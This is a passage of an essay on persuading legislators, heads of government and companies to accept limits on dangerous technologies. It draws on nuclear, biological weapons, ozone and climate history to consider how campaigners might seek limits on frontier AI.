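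Colleagues talking to each other could ruin the comparison. If a briefing raises a legislator's support by 10 points and the support of an officemate on the waiting list then rises by 8, the trial will find a difference of only 2. The group can largely avoid this by drawing lots for clusters of close colleagues instead of individuals, so that officemates are always in the same half. This requires a larger trial, because close colleagues tend to behave alike and each adds less new information. With clusters of three and a modest correlation of 0.1 between colleagues' decisions, the trial needs 20% more people, or about 330 instead of 276.

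The same method could test whether it is better to open with extinction or with a recent incident, by comparing two versions of the briefing instead of using a waiting list. If 48.5% of politicians signed after one version and 38.5% after the other, detecting the difference reliably would take about 760 meetings. Detecting a 20-point difference would take about 180.

Testing both openings on the public first would be cheaper. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary people, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. An opening that doesn't persuade ordinary people is therefore unlikely to be worth testing in hundreds of meetings with politicians. Success with the public wouldn't guarantee success with politicians, though, because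 they also face party and career pressures.

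## Reaching heads of government: nuclear and biological weapons

There are too few heads of government for a randomised trial, so the evidence on persuading them comes from history. Since 1939, scientists and former officials have repeatedly warned presidents and prime ministers about nuclear and biological weapons. One warning helped to start the US atomic bomb programme, and another brought suspicion on the person who gave it. In the clearest success, the United States gave up its biological weapons, although the Soviet Union was secretly building more of its own.

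### Einstein, Szilard and Roosevelt, 1939

The physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, but lacked the political connections to get the US government's attention. According to EBSCO's *Albert Einstein's Letter to Franklin D. Roosevelt*, Szilard enlisted Albert Einstein, who first wrote to an acquaintance, the Belgian ambassador. When nothing came of that, Szilard found Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew President Roosevelt personally and agreed to deliver a letter by hand.

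Einstein's letter is dated 2 August 1939, but Sachs did not present it to Roosevelt until 11 October. The Library of Congress (2020) says Sachs waited for a meeting because he was afraid Roosevelt would overlook or misunderstand the letter. OSTI's *Einstein Letter*, an official US history, attributes the delay to Roosevelt's preoccupation with events in Europe. At the meeting, Sachs read the letter aloud and stressed what nuclear research could mean in German hands. According to the Nuclear Museum, Roosevelt replied, "What you are after is to see the Nazis don't blow us up."

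Roosevelt set up a committee within days, but only $6,000 in funding followed, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). The United States launched a full industrial effort two years later, the day before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. By then the British had shared research suggesting that a bomb was possible. The letter put the subject on the government's agenda, and the Nuclear Museum calls it vital, but the British findings probably had more influence on the decision to build a bomb.

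Szilard and Einstein asked the government to keep in touch with physicists, secure uranium and speed up experiments, rather than to show restraint. They appealed to fear of a rival, and a leader who fears a rival's weapon will usually want to build it first. Germany never came close to building a bomb, and Einstein later said that if he had known this he "would have never lifted a finger", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*. Warnings about AI have similarly led some people to found AI companies. If a briefing describes a danger without asking for a limit, the listener has to choose the remedy and may choose to build the technology.

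### Bohr, Churchill and Roosevelt, 1944

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the Allied bomb project. According to an essay in the New York Review of Books, he knew Russia well enough to be sure the wartime alliance would not survive the peace, and he expected an arms race larger than any before. He wanted the British and Americans to consult the Soviet Union about controlling the bomb before it was built. He later explained in an open letter to the United Nations, reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, that early talks might have created the trust needed for cooperation on other matters.

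Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944. The meeting went badly, and Churchill spent much of it arguing with his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell. Bohr wrote to Churchill afterwards, with his permission, but presented the letter mainly as a report on the project's scientific side (Bohr, 1944, *Bohr Letter to Churchill*).

Roosevelt was much friendlier. Bohr reached him through Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, and met him that August. According to johnw in *The Thinkability of Nuclear Weapons*, Roosevelt thought Stalin might be realistic enough to see the value of cooperating, and promised to raise Bohr's ideas with Churchill in September.

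In September, however, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected a suggestion to tell the world about the bomb as a step towards international control, according to their note in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill ”Tube Alloys” Deal*. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". A few days later Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, that Frankfurter had come to him very worried about the secret project. Bush (1944), in *Bush's Memo of Conference*, noted that the president had apparently pretended not to know what Frankfurter was talking about.

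Bohr had reached the president through a judge, which backfired because the judge was not supposed to know about the bomb. Bush and General Groves, the project's military head, saw little danger that Bohr would be indiscreet about its most secret parts, according to Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*. But nobody had asked them before the two leaders signed.

A better messenger might not have helped. Bush and a colleague, James Conant, had recently given the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, their own memorandum on post-war control. According to Turchetti, US officials filed away a memorandum to Stimson that recommended a "free interchange of scientific information", and they kept the knowledge secret because they hoped for a monopoly. Roosevelt and Churchill believed they were about to own a decisive weapon. Bohr was asking them to risk that advantage in the middle of a war to reduce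 a danger that was still years away.

It is also unclear whether Stalin would have agreed to anything. Soviet spies had already told him about the project, so telling him officially would have given away less than Churchill feared, but it might have earned less goodwill than Bohr hoped.

### Meselson, Kissinger and Nixon, 1969

In 1963 the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson took a summer job at the US government's new arms control agency and visited Fort Detrick, where the army developed germ weapons. A colonel showed him a building for making anthrax spores, which he explained would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson, interviewed at 94 in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, remembers realising that this was the best possible argument for getting rid of them. Most countries couldn't afford nuclear weapons, which gave the United States an advantage that a cheap weapon of similar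 power would destroy. It was therefore in America's interest that nobody developed one.

Meselson thought the argument was unanswerable, but it took six years to reach a president who acted on it. McGeorge Bundy, then national security adviser, had hired Meselson at Harvard but was too busy to take up the subject. In 1966 Meselson helped organise a petition to President Johnson that thousands of scientists signed, but it had no effect.

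Then Richard Nixon won the presidency and chose Henry Kissinger as national security adviser. Kissinger's Harvard office was next to Meselson's laboratory, and they often ate lunch in the same building. Meselson had also driven Kissinger around Europe during a Pugwash conference, one of a series of private meetings where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed weapons. (The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the first, held in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957.) After the election they ran into each other at Boston airport. Kissinger asked, "What should I do about your thing?" and Meselson offered to write some papers.

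Meselson also sought support in Congress. He started with young congressional aides, who were easy to meet because they were always looking for material for their bosses, and later gave a classified briefing to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. On 25 November 1969, Nixon renounced biological weapons.

The policy on toxins, which are poisons that living things produce but chemists can also make, was still undecided. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of using them, and the State Department wanted to give them up entirely. Kissinger proposed a compromise that would ban only toxins made by living organisms. Nixon chose the complete ban. Meselson's paper on toxins was mostly technical, but he had added a section on the president's authority and credibility, in which he quoted a newspaper editorial's question about how a president could renounce nerve gas "only to accept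 botulism". Kissinger later told him that this section was the only part that had mattered to Nixon.

This is second-hand testimony, and Meselson's memory isn't perfect. In the same interview he credits Ronald Reagan with a missile defence proposal from Nixon's time. But he has the copy of the paper that Kissinger's assistant marked up, so somebody in the White House read it closely.

Nixon had other reasons to act. In 1968 a nerve gas test in Utah had gone wrong and killed thousands of sheep, and a television documentary about it in February 1969 alarmed the public and Congress. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked Kissinger for a review of chemical and biological weapons that April, and in July Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons. When the National Security Council met in November, only the chairman of the Joint Chiefs defended the biological weapons programme, and Nixon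 remarked that public relations were very important. Meselson's argument had not changed since 1963, but the president now needed an answer to a public embarrassment.

Accounts differ on how useful the weapons were. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* describes a programme that had "finally reached fruition" after 25 years of effort. Meselson says that Fort Detrick had great trouble interesting any of the armed services in its products. Both accounts can be right, since a weapon can work well and still be of little use to a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. Nixon could accept unilateral restraint because he was giving up very little, whereas the head of an AI company would be giving up more.

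### The convention and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. A government that thinks a weapon is nearly worthless has little reason to insist on inspections. The argument that persuaded Nixon, that biological weapons were nearly worthless, may therefore have made the treaty easier both to sign and to break.

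The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it at once. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to build a large new programme to between 1969 and 1971, at almost the same time as Nixon's renunciation. The programme aimed to use genetic engineering to create germs better suited to war than natural ones. Soviet biology lagged far behind the West's, and Zilinskas describes scientists who "play[ed] the military card" to bring genetic engineering into Soviet research. Soviet biologists were therefore giving their leaders a reason to build better germ weapons in the same years that Meselson was advising Nixon against such weapons.

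The National Interest's *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)* reports that Biopreparat, the civilian part of the programme, employed 50,000 people. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violations in 1992. The key documents are still secret, so nobody outside the Russian government knows exactly what Soviet leaders were thinking.

A former Soviet negotiator once gave Meselson an argument for a treaty even without inspections. When a government committee considers a secret weapons programme, someone from the foreign ministry can ask what will happen if the other side finds out. This reasoning is sensible and may have stopped other countries, but it did not stop the Soviet Union.

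Diplomats later tried to add inspections to the convention, and Meselson blames their failure partly on the American drug industry's trade association. It assumed that inspections would hurt its members but, as far as he knows, never asked any chief executives. When Meselson asked Roy Vagelos, the head of Merck, Vagelos said the company would welcome inspectors in its factories because its valuable secrets were in its research laboratories. By then the United States had abandoned the talks. The chemical industry, by contrast, helped design the inspections for the chemical weapons treaty. Monsanto and DuPont each released an employee for the work, partly to protect the industry's interests. Campaigners for a limit on AI should therefore ask company heads directly which inspections they could accept, before a trade association takes a position on their behalf.

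### Reagan and the war scare, 1983

On 10 October 1983, Ronald Reagan watched an advance copy of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. He wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He also wrote that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to prevent a nuclear war, so the film didn't turn him against nuclear weapons as such.

A month later NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that simulated a war with the Soviet Union and ended with a mock nuclear release. Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer who secretly worked for Britain, reported that Moscow had feared a real attack. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, recalled of the president that "it did bother him" that the Soviets could believe this, according to Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021). A diary entry published by the National Security Archive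 shows that on 16 November Reagan discussed with Secretary of State George Shultz a private channel to Moscow that would bypass the bureaucracy. On 18 November Reagan wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. In January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union.

How frightened the Soviet leaders were is still disputed. A US intelligence advisory board concluded that the United States might have put relations on a "hair trigger", according to the History News Network. Miles is sceptical in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. Mikhail Gorbachev, a member of the Soviet leadership at the time, recalled knowing nothing of a war alert, according to the Heritage Foundation's *"1983" and "The Brink" Review*. Reagan was unsure, and in early 1984 he asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders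 really feared the United States or were only making propaganda.

This episode matters for persuasion because Reagan took the fear seriously, which gave him a reason to reassure the Soviet Union even if he didn't trust it. But he had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and he had already met the Soviet ambassador in February 1983, months before the film and the exercise. They probably strengthened an intention he already had, so they are poor evidence that a film or a frightening report could persuade a leader who wasn't already inclined that way.

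### Scientists, physicians and Gorbachev

Reagan needed a Soviet partner, and much of the research on persuading Soviet leaders concerns what political scientists call epistemic communities, networks of experts who share an understanding of how a problem works and what to do about it. Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) traces one such network of American strategists and scientists around 1960. They argued that two enemies could share an interest in keeping deterrence stable, and that missile defences would provoke each side to build more missiles. Some of them joined the Kennedy administration, and they put their case to Soviet scientists at Pugwash conferences and other meetings.

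Soviet leaders were unconvinced at first. When the Americans proposed limiting missile defences at a summit in 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin replied that defence was moral and attack was not. Five years later the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Adler gives the experts much of the credit, although missile defences were also expensive and unreliable, and the Soviet Union had reason to fear that the Americans would build better ones.

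Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) follows these contacts into the Gorbachev years. Its main argument is that a country's political system determines how much access to its officials can achieve. Foreign scientists found it very hard to reach a Soviet leader, but a leader who agreed with them could change policy quickly. Campaigners could meet American officials far more easily, but then had to build support across Congress, the military and several agencies.

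The American cardiologist Bernard Lown and the Soviet cardiologist Evgeni Chazov founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War in 1980. Chazov treated the Soviet leadership, which gave the group unusually good access to it. Lown urged Gorbachev to continue a Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests that had begun in August 1985. Gorbachev extended it several times, but the United States kept testing. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after 18 months of unilateral restraint that had not led to a coordinated limit.

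The physicists' work proved more useful because it dealt with verification. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place American seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. The Soviet Union let the monitors in, though American officials had doubted for decades that it would allow foreign monitors on its territory.

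The remaining obstacle to a missile treaty was Reagan's plan for a space-based missile defence, which Gorbachev had insisted on limiting as part of any deal. Soviet physicists told him that it probably wouldn't work and that cheap countermeasures could defeat it if it did. In February 1987 Andrei Sakharov, the dissident physicist whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, argued publicly for separating the two issues. Gorbachev did so two weeks later. In December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles and allowed each side to inspect the other's bases.

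Other scholars give more weight to money and military pressure. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that the Soviet economy was falling so far behind that some kind of retreat was very likely. NATO had begun deploying new missiles in Europe in late 1983, which gave the Soviet Union something to gain from a deal. Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev was also pressing him to separate the issues.

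Economic decline is a good explanation of why Gorbachev wanted an agreement, but a weaker one of why he dropped his main condition when he did. The economy had been in trouble for years, and earlier leaders had responded differently. The scientists probably mattered most in making an agreement look safe to a leader who already wanted one.

### Four former officials call for abolition, 2007

In *A World Free of Nuclear Weapons*, published in the *Wall Street Journal*, Shultz, Perry and colleagues (2007) called for the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons. George Shultz and Henry Kissinger had been Republican secretaries of state, William Perry a Democratic defence secretary, and Sam Nunn a Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee. They argued that deterrence between Washington and Moscow had become obsolete and that the greater danger was others acquiring nuclear weapons.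 Krieger (2007), in *Four Cold Warriors' plea for a nuclear-free world*, was amazed more by who had made the proposal than by its content.

A year later, *Toward a Nuclear-Free World* (Shultz, Perry and colleagues, 2008) quoted Gorbachev and the British foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, in support. Barack Obama met the four in the Oval Office in May 2009. Time's *Gorbachev, Shultz, Nunn, Perry Urge a Nuclear-Free World* reported that Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, had agreed to work towards a world without nuclear weapons.

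The main practical result was New START, a 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The four were only partly responsible for it, because an earlier treaty was about to expire and Obama had favoured disarmament before he took office. To get New START through the Senate, he promised to spend more than $80 billion on modernising the American weapons complex.

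Because all four authors had left office, they had little to lose by taking a public stand, but they also couldn't carry out what they proposed. The first step they asked for was "intensive work" with the leaders of the nuclear powers to make abolition a joint enterprise, which is more a hope than a request a president could grant. Their emphasis had also shifted by 2010, when Shultz and colleagues titled an article "How to Protect our Nuclear Deterrent".

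The position in December 2026 is worse than when they began. The INF Treaty ended in 2019. New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a limit on their strategic weapons for the first time in decades, as Lewis and Stein discuss in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026). Russia had offered to keep the limits in place, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In September a Kremlin spokesman said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

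On 19 November, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in the three leaders' statement. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable and that Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply.

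These leaders are already aware of the danger, but their unequal arsenals make it hard to agree on limits. Trump told Fox News that morning that a country needs only "about ten" nuclear weapons. He said that when China was asked to stop its build-up, it asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 of its own weapons, which he called "a hard thing to do". Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has less reason to accept a limit, because it has more than 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each. One hopeful sign is that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two must make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

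### Comparing the cases

| Leader and date | Messenger | Timing | Leader's own stake | Request | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt, 1939 | An economist he knew, with Einstein's name | War had just begun in Europe | Fear of a German bomb | Support research | Not relevant |
| Churchill and Roosevelt, 1944 | A famous physicist, partly through a judge | Bomb unfinished, war still on | Hope of a monopoly | Consult Stalin about control | Not worked out |
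| Nixon, 1969 | A biologist his adviser knew well | After an accident and public alarm | Good publicity at little cost | End one programme | None, and the Soviet Union cheated |
| Reagan and Gorbachev, 1983–87 | Advisers, physicians and physicists | A new Soviet leader and new missiles in Europe | Fear of war, and Soviet costs | Scrap one class of missile | Inspections on both sides |
| Several leaders, 2007 onwards | Four respected former officials | Shortly before a sympathetic president | Prestige, against the loss of a deterrent | Work towards abolition | Left to later treaties |

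Five cases are too few to show which of the five factors was decisive. Access to the leader clearly wasn't enough, since Bohr spoke to Churchill and Roosevelt in person and didn't persuade them. It wasn't necessary either, since Meselson never met Nixon. The leader's own stake seems to have mattered more. Nixon and Gorbachev each wanted something that the proposal gave them, while Churchill and Roosevelt were being asked to give something up. Nixon and Gorbachev were also asked for things they could grant fairly soon.

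Frontier AI resembles nuclear weapons in 1944 more than biological weapons in 1969. Leaders see it as a possible source of decisive advantage, and telling them how powerful it will be may make them want it more. An appeal to a president would have to explain why winning the race would not make the country safe, for instance because nobody can yet control the system the winner would build. Meselson's argument may also apply to AI that helps people make weapons. The most powerful countries have the most to lose if almost anyone can make a weapon of mass destruction cheaply, so they have a selfish reason to limit such models.

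### The appeals that people forget

These cases are not a fair sample. People retell the Einstein letter because a bomb followed, and Meselson's story because Nixon acted. Szilard's later appeals are much less famous. Before the war ended, he gave a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, but failed to persuade him. After the war, he wanted to write to Stalin about ending the deadlock between the two powers. American law restricts private dealings with foreign governments, and Szilard could not get permission to send the letter, so he had to publish it as a magazine article, *To Stalin*.

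In June 1945 a group of scientists on the bomb project, including Szilard, wrote *The Franck Report*, a secret 16-page paper on the coming arms race and how to control it. They recommended demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on people. The United States bombed Hiroshima less than two months later.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 100 people appeal to a head of government and 5 succeed. If later writers remember 4 of the successes and only 5 of the 95 failures, the success rate among the remembered cases is 44% (4 ÷ 9), when the true rate is 5%.

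The record is also biased towards the people who tell the stories. Much of the evidence about Meselson's influence comes from Meselson. NTI's *The Nuclear Security Project* (2021), which says of the 2007 campaign that "The Impact Is Clear", is a brochure for the four authors' own project. Nobody has compiled a list of all the scientists who tried to warn a president, with what each asked for and what happened next, so the true success rate is unknown.

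Meselson advises anyone working on other weapons today to "Go to the top." He adds that he might not have managed it if he hadn't known Kissinger, and that even a very distinguished person usually finds it difficult.

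## Winning over firms and investors who profit from the danger

A company that profits from a dangerous product has more to lose from a limit than Nixon did from giving up biological weapons, and it usually fights the limit. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, fought limits on them for over a decade. It then backed an international limit in 1986, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making the chemicals. Oil companies and banks later made similar-sounding promises about climate change, but those promises have achieved much less.

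### DuPont changes its position twice

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap and not poisonous. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, and to make foam and clean electronic circuits. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), who had help from DuPont officials, report in *There's Money in the Air* that DuPont then had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

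DuPont promised in 1975 to stop producing CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. But it assured Congress that it was safe to wait two or three years for better science, and a spokesman warned that businesses connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. Consumers nevertheless cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most aerosols. The pressure then eased as new studies lowered the expected ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4% and the Reagan administration showed little interest in regulation. DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes.

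In 1985 British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following June, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began reviewing the evidence and found that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone under almost every scenario they tested. That September DuPont endorsed a worldwide limit that would hold production at roughly its existing level, though it still maintained that there was no imminent danger. But it later supported the Montreal Protocol, the September 1987 treaty that required a 50% cut over about a decade.

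The second change came in March 1988, when a scientific panel set up by NASA reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. Less than a week after the report, DuPont's senior management agreed to phase out CFCs completely. The chairman, Richard Heckert, told senators about the decision in a letter that gave no date for ending production, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*.

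### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont said it acted because of the science. Heckert said that "as soon as hard evidence did appear, we didn't hesitate to act", and another official told Congress that nobody discussed money during the week of the decision. This explanation fits DuPont's actions in 1988 fairly well, but it fits those in 1986 less well, because scientists were still arguing then about whether chlorine had caused the ozone hole. European producers such as Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) could read the same research and kept resisting. Maxwell and Briscoe think the 1986 decision was the important one, since customers in a growing market would start looking for alternatives as soon as they expected a cap on supply.

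Reputation seems to have affected the timing. In 1988 DuPont's head of external affairs argued that a rival would announce a phase-out first if DuPont didn't, and wanted the company to get the credit. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, thinks public relations probably mattered in 1986 as well, because CFCs weren't profitable enough to be worth much bad publicity. Fear of lawsuits is another possible motive, but Maxwell and Briscoe give it no role in their detailed account.

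CFC producers could also profit from switching to substitutes. The two most common CFCs were commodities whose price, after inflation, had not risen for more than a decade. A DuPont manager later explained, in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". The substitutes needed difficult chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, which would keep small competitors out. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much as CFCs. Coolant is a small part of a refrigerator's cost, so buyers would hardly notice the increase. But nobody would pay the higher price while CFCs were still on sale, so the market for substitutes depended on governments ending CFC sales.

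Sunstein relies heavily on two histories of the negotiations, by the policy scholar Edward Parson and by Richard Benedick, a senior American negotiator. Following Parson, he links American industry's shift in 1986 to progress on safe substitutes. European companies suspected that DuPont had secretly finished developing them, which was probably an exaggeration. In 1980, DuPont had patented a process for making the leading alternative, according to Dialogue Earth. But even after DuPont called for a phase-out, its officials said replacements for the main uses were at least five years away (Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*).

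The substitutes can't be the whole explanation, because DuPont had known about several of them since the late 1970s and had shelved the research when the threat of regulation receded. That threat returned in 1986. American producers had already lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the aerosol ban, while European governments let their own companies carry on. Now officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were saying that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up. Steed and the director of the industry's lobbying group concluded that strict American rules were coming unless the industry acted first.

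DuPont had to choose between a strict limit on American companies alone and a more moderate limit on all companies, and the moderate limit suited it better. Its support for the treaty also depended on assurances from American officials that European producers would gain no advantage.

DuPont's changes of strategy on CFCs did not require new leaders. Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, found that management was consistent throughout them. Maxwell and Briscoe, however, give some credit to Irving Shapiro, the lawyer who became chief executive in 1974 and taught the company to work with regulators instead of fighting every bill. That habit helped DuPont anticipate the rules and win over its customers before it announced anything.

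The new business was less profitable than DuPont had hoped. Electronics companies switched to cleaning circuits with water-based solutions, or found ways to skip the cleaning. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and set an eventual end date for the most widely used substitute, which also harmed ozone, though much less. A company that hopes to profit from a limit has to worry that campaigners will target its replacement product next. Promising not to restrict the replacement would make the limit more attractive to the company, but keeping that promise would be a mistake if the replacement proved dangerous.

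### What the treaty was worth to the United States

The Reagan administration was divided over how far to go. Benedick recalled that "a major break" came when the President's Council of Economic Advisers compared costs and benefits, and found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. The EPA reached a similar conclusion. Sunstein gives its estimates for the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars:

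| | Benefits | Costs | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States cuts CFCs alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| All parties carry out the treaty | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

The United States would have gained from limiting ozone-depleting chemicals even if no other country did, with benefits about 65 times the costs, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. It still had a strong reason to want a treaty, because other countries' production was growing. The forecast loss of ozone by 2100 was 50% without controls, 49% if only the United States acted, and 1.2% under the treaty.

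These figures are uncertain. The EPA counted skin cancer deaths as far ahead as 2165, and a later estimate put the global net benefits at only about $900 billion, probably in large part because it stopped at 2060. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefits fiftyfold, both options would still have been worth the cost.

*Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* argues, in response to Sunstein, that a large national benefit doesn't guarantee that a government will act. This fits Olson's point about small groups of opponents. By 1987, though, the American companies best placed to block the treaty had decided they could accept it. DuPont probably contributed most by changing its position, which left the officials who opposed a treaty with much less support from industry.

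### Making it expensive to stay out

Many other countries had less to gain than the United States. The economist Scott Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty of this kind has to get countries to join, get them to comply, and still require large cuts. Doing only one or two of these is easy. For example, nearly every country will join a treaty that requires nothing.

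The Montreal Protocol's main tool was a ban on members trading CFCs, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. Each new member therefore made staying out more expensive for the rest. Suppose a country earns a profit of 1 a year from exporting refrigerators to each of ten countries, and building them without CFCs would cost it an extra 3 a year. If two of those countries have joined the treaty, staying out costs it 2 a year in lost profit, so it stays out. Once four have joined, staying out costs 4, and joining is cheaper.

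A threat like this works only if other countries believe it. Barrett argues that this one was believable because members had a selfish reason to carry it out. If they had kept buying from outsiders, CFC production would have moved to countries without limits, a problem economists call leakage. Members never had to use the ban. The negotiators also considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards, but dropped the idea when experts advised that it was unworkable.

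A threat alone was not enough to win over developing countries. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used over 90% of the world's CFCs. The treaty gave developing countries about ten extra years before their cuts began. From 1990, rich countries also paid developing countries' compliance costs through a special fund, which had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. In return, developing countries accepted the same final limits as rich ones.

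The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, shows what happens without such incentives. Developing countries had no limits, and the United States stayed out. A member that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the next period's limit required that member's consent, so it could hold out for one loose enough to cancel the penalty. Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2005 they were 25% above it.

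Barrett believes the design of the Montreal Protocol made a huge difference, but also that the starting conditions were "unusually favourable". The companies that made CFCs were best placed to make the replacements, and the treaty opened a new market for them as it closed the old one. Ozone loss also harmed every country, whereas some countries expected to gain from mild warming.

### A warning to investors about climate change

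Maxwell and Briscoe predicted in 1997 that climate policy would not have these advantages, because its costs would fall on a few industries while its benefits would be widely spread. Many rich and powerful people pushed for it anyway.

The investor Tom Steyer warned a group of major financiers in August 2012 that climate change might be the biggest future risk to the American economy. They reacted as if he had said that "what's going to make a difference in the economy is unicorns", according to Our World's *Tom Steyer*. Steyer left his hedge fund that December. Soon afterwards he founded the Risky Business Project with Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, and Henry Paulson, a former Republican treasury secretary. Its committee included the executive chairman of the food company Cargill and George Shultz, one of the four former officials who had called for abolishing nuclear weapons.

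The Risky Business Project commissioned the kind of risk assessment that investors are used to reading. Gordon (2014), in *Risky Business*, reported that if emissions continued on their current path, between $66 billion and $106 billion of existing coastal property in the United States would probably be below sea level by 2050. The report also estimated a 1-in-20 chance that the figure would exceed $701 billion by 2100. The project published its results by region and industry so a company could look up its own exposure.

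This was a sensible way to get the attention of people who thought the subject was a fantasy. But the project deliberately left the solutions to its readers. It called on American businesses to "rise to the challenge" and help government set rules, without proposing any. An investor who believed every number could sell a beach hotel, which would protect the investor but not reduce emissions. DuPont had no similar way to protect itself, because by 1986 it expected American regulation to apply to its factories whatever it did.

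Bloomberg, Paulson and Steyer all had power of their own. Their example suggests that credible messengers with their own money can make concern about a danger respectable in business circles, but there is little sign that they made a limit more likely. The United States still had no national price on carbon seven years later, when an oil company's support for one turned into a scandal.

### ExxonMobil's support for a carbon tax

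The Climate Leadership Council, formed in 2017, campaigned for a tax on carbon emissions. ExxonMobil was a founding member, and BP, Goldman Sachs and Microsoft took part (Crowley and Natter, 2021, *Exxon booted from climate group after lobbyist goes off script*). On paper, this resembles the DuPont case, with a company asking for a cost on its own product as long as its competitors paid it too.

In May 2021 reporters from Unearthed, Greenpeace's investigative unit, posed as recruiters and recorded a video call with Keith McCoy, a senior Exxon lobbyist. McCoy said that nobody was going to propose "a tax on all Americans" and that the company more or less knew this. Supporting one, he said, "gives us a talking point". He also said he talked every week to the office of Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator whose vote was crucial, to get climate measures and corporate tax rises removed from a bill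 that was actually before Congress. He said one of those tax rises would cost Exxon close to a billion dollars (Unearthed's *Inside Exxon's playbook*).

Exxon replied that McCoy had no part in developing its policies and that it was firmly committed to carbon pricing. McCoy also thought he was talking to a recruiter and may have wanted to seem shrewd. So the recording alone doesn't prove what Exxon's leaders intended.

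Exxon's record is more damaging. Its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, first endorsed a carbon tax in January 2009, as an alternative to the stricter scheme that the incoming Obama administration wanted. In 2013, after that scheme had failed in Congress, Tillerson said, "I would not support putting a carbon tax in place today". Argus Media's *ExxonMobil suspended from climate group* reported that the council suspended Exxon in August 2021 and that the company called the decision "disappointing and counterproductive".

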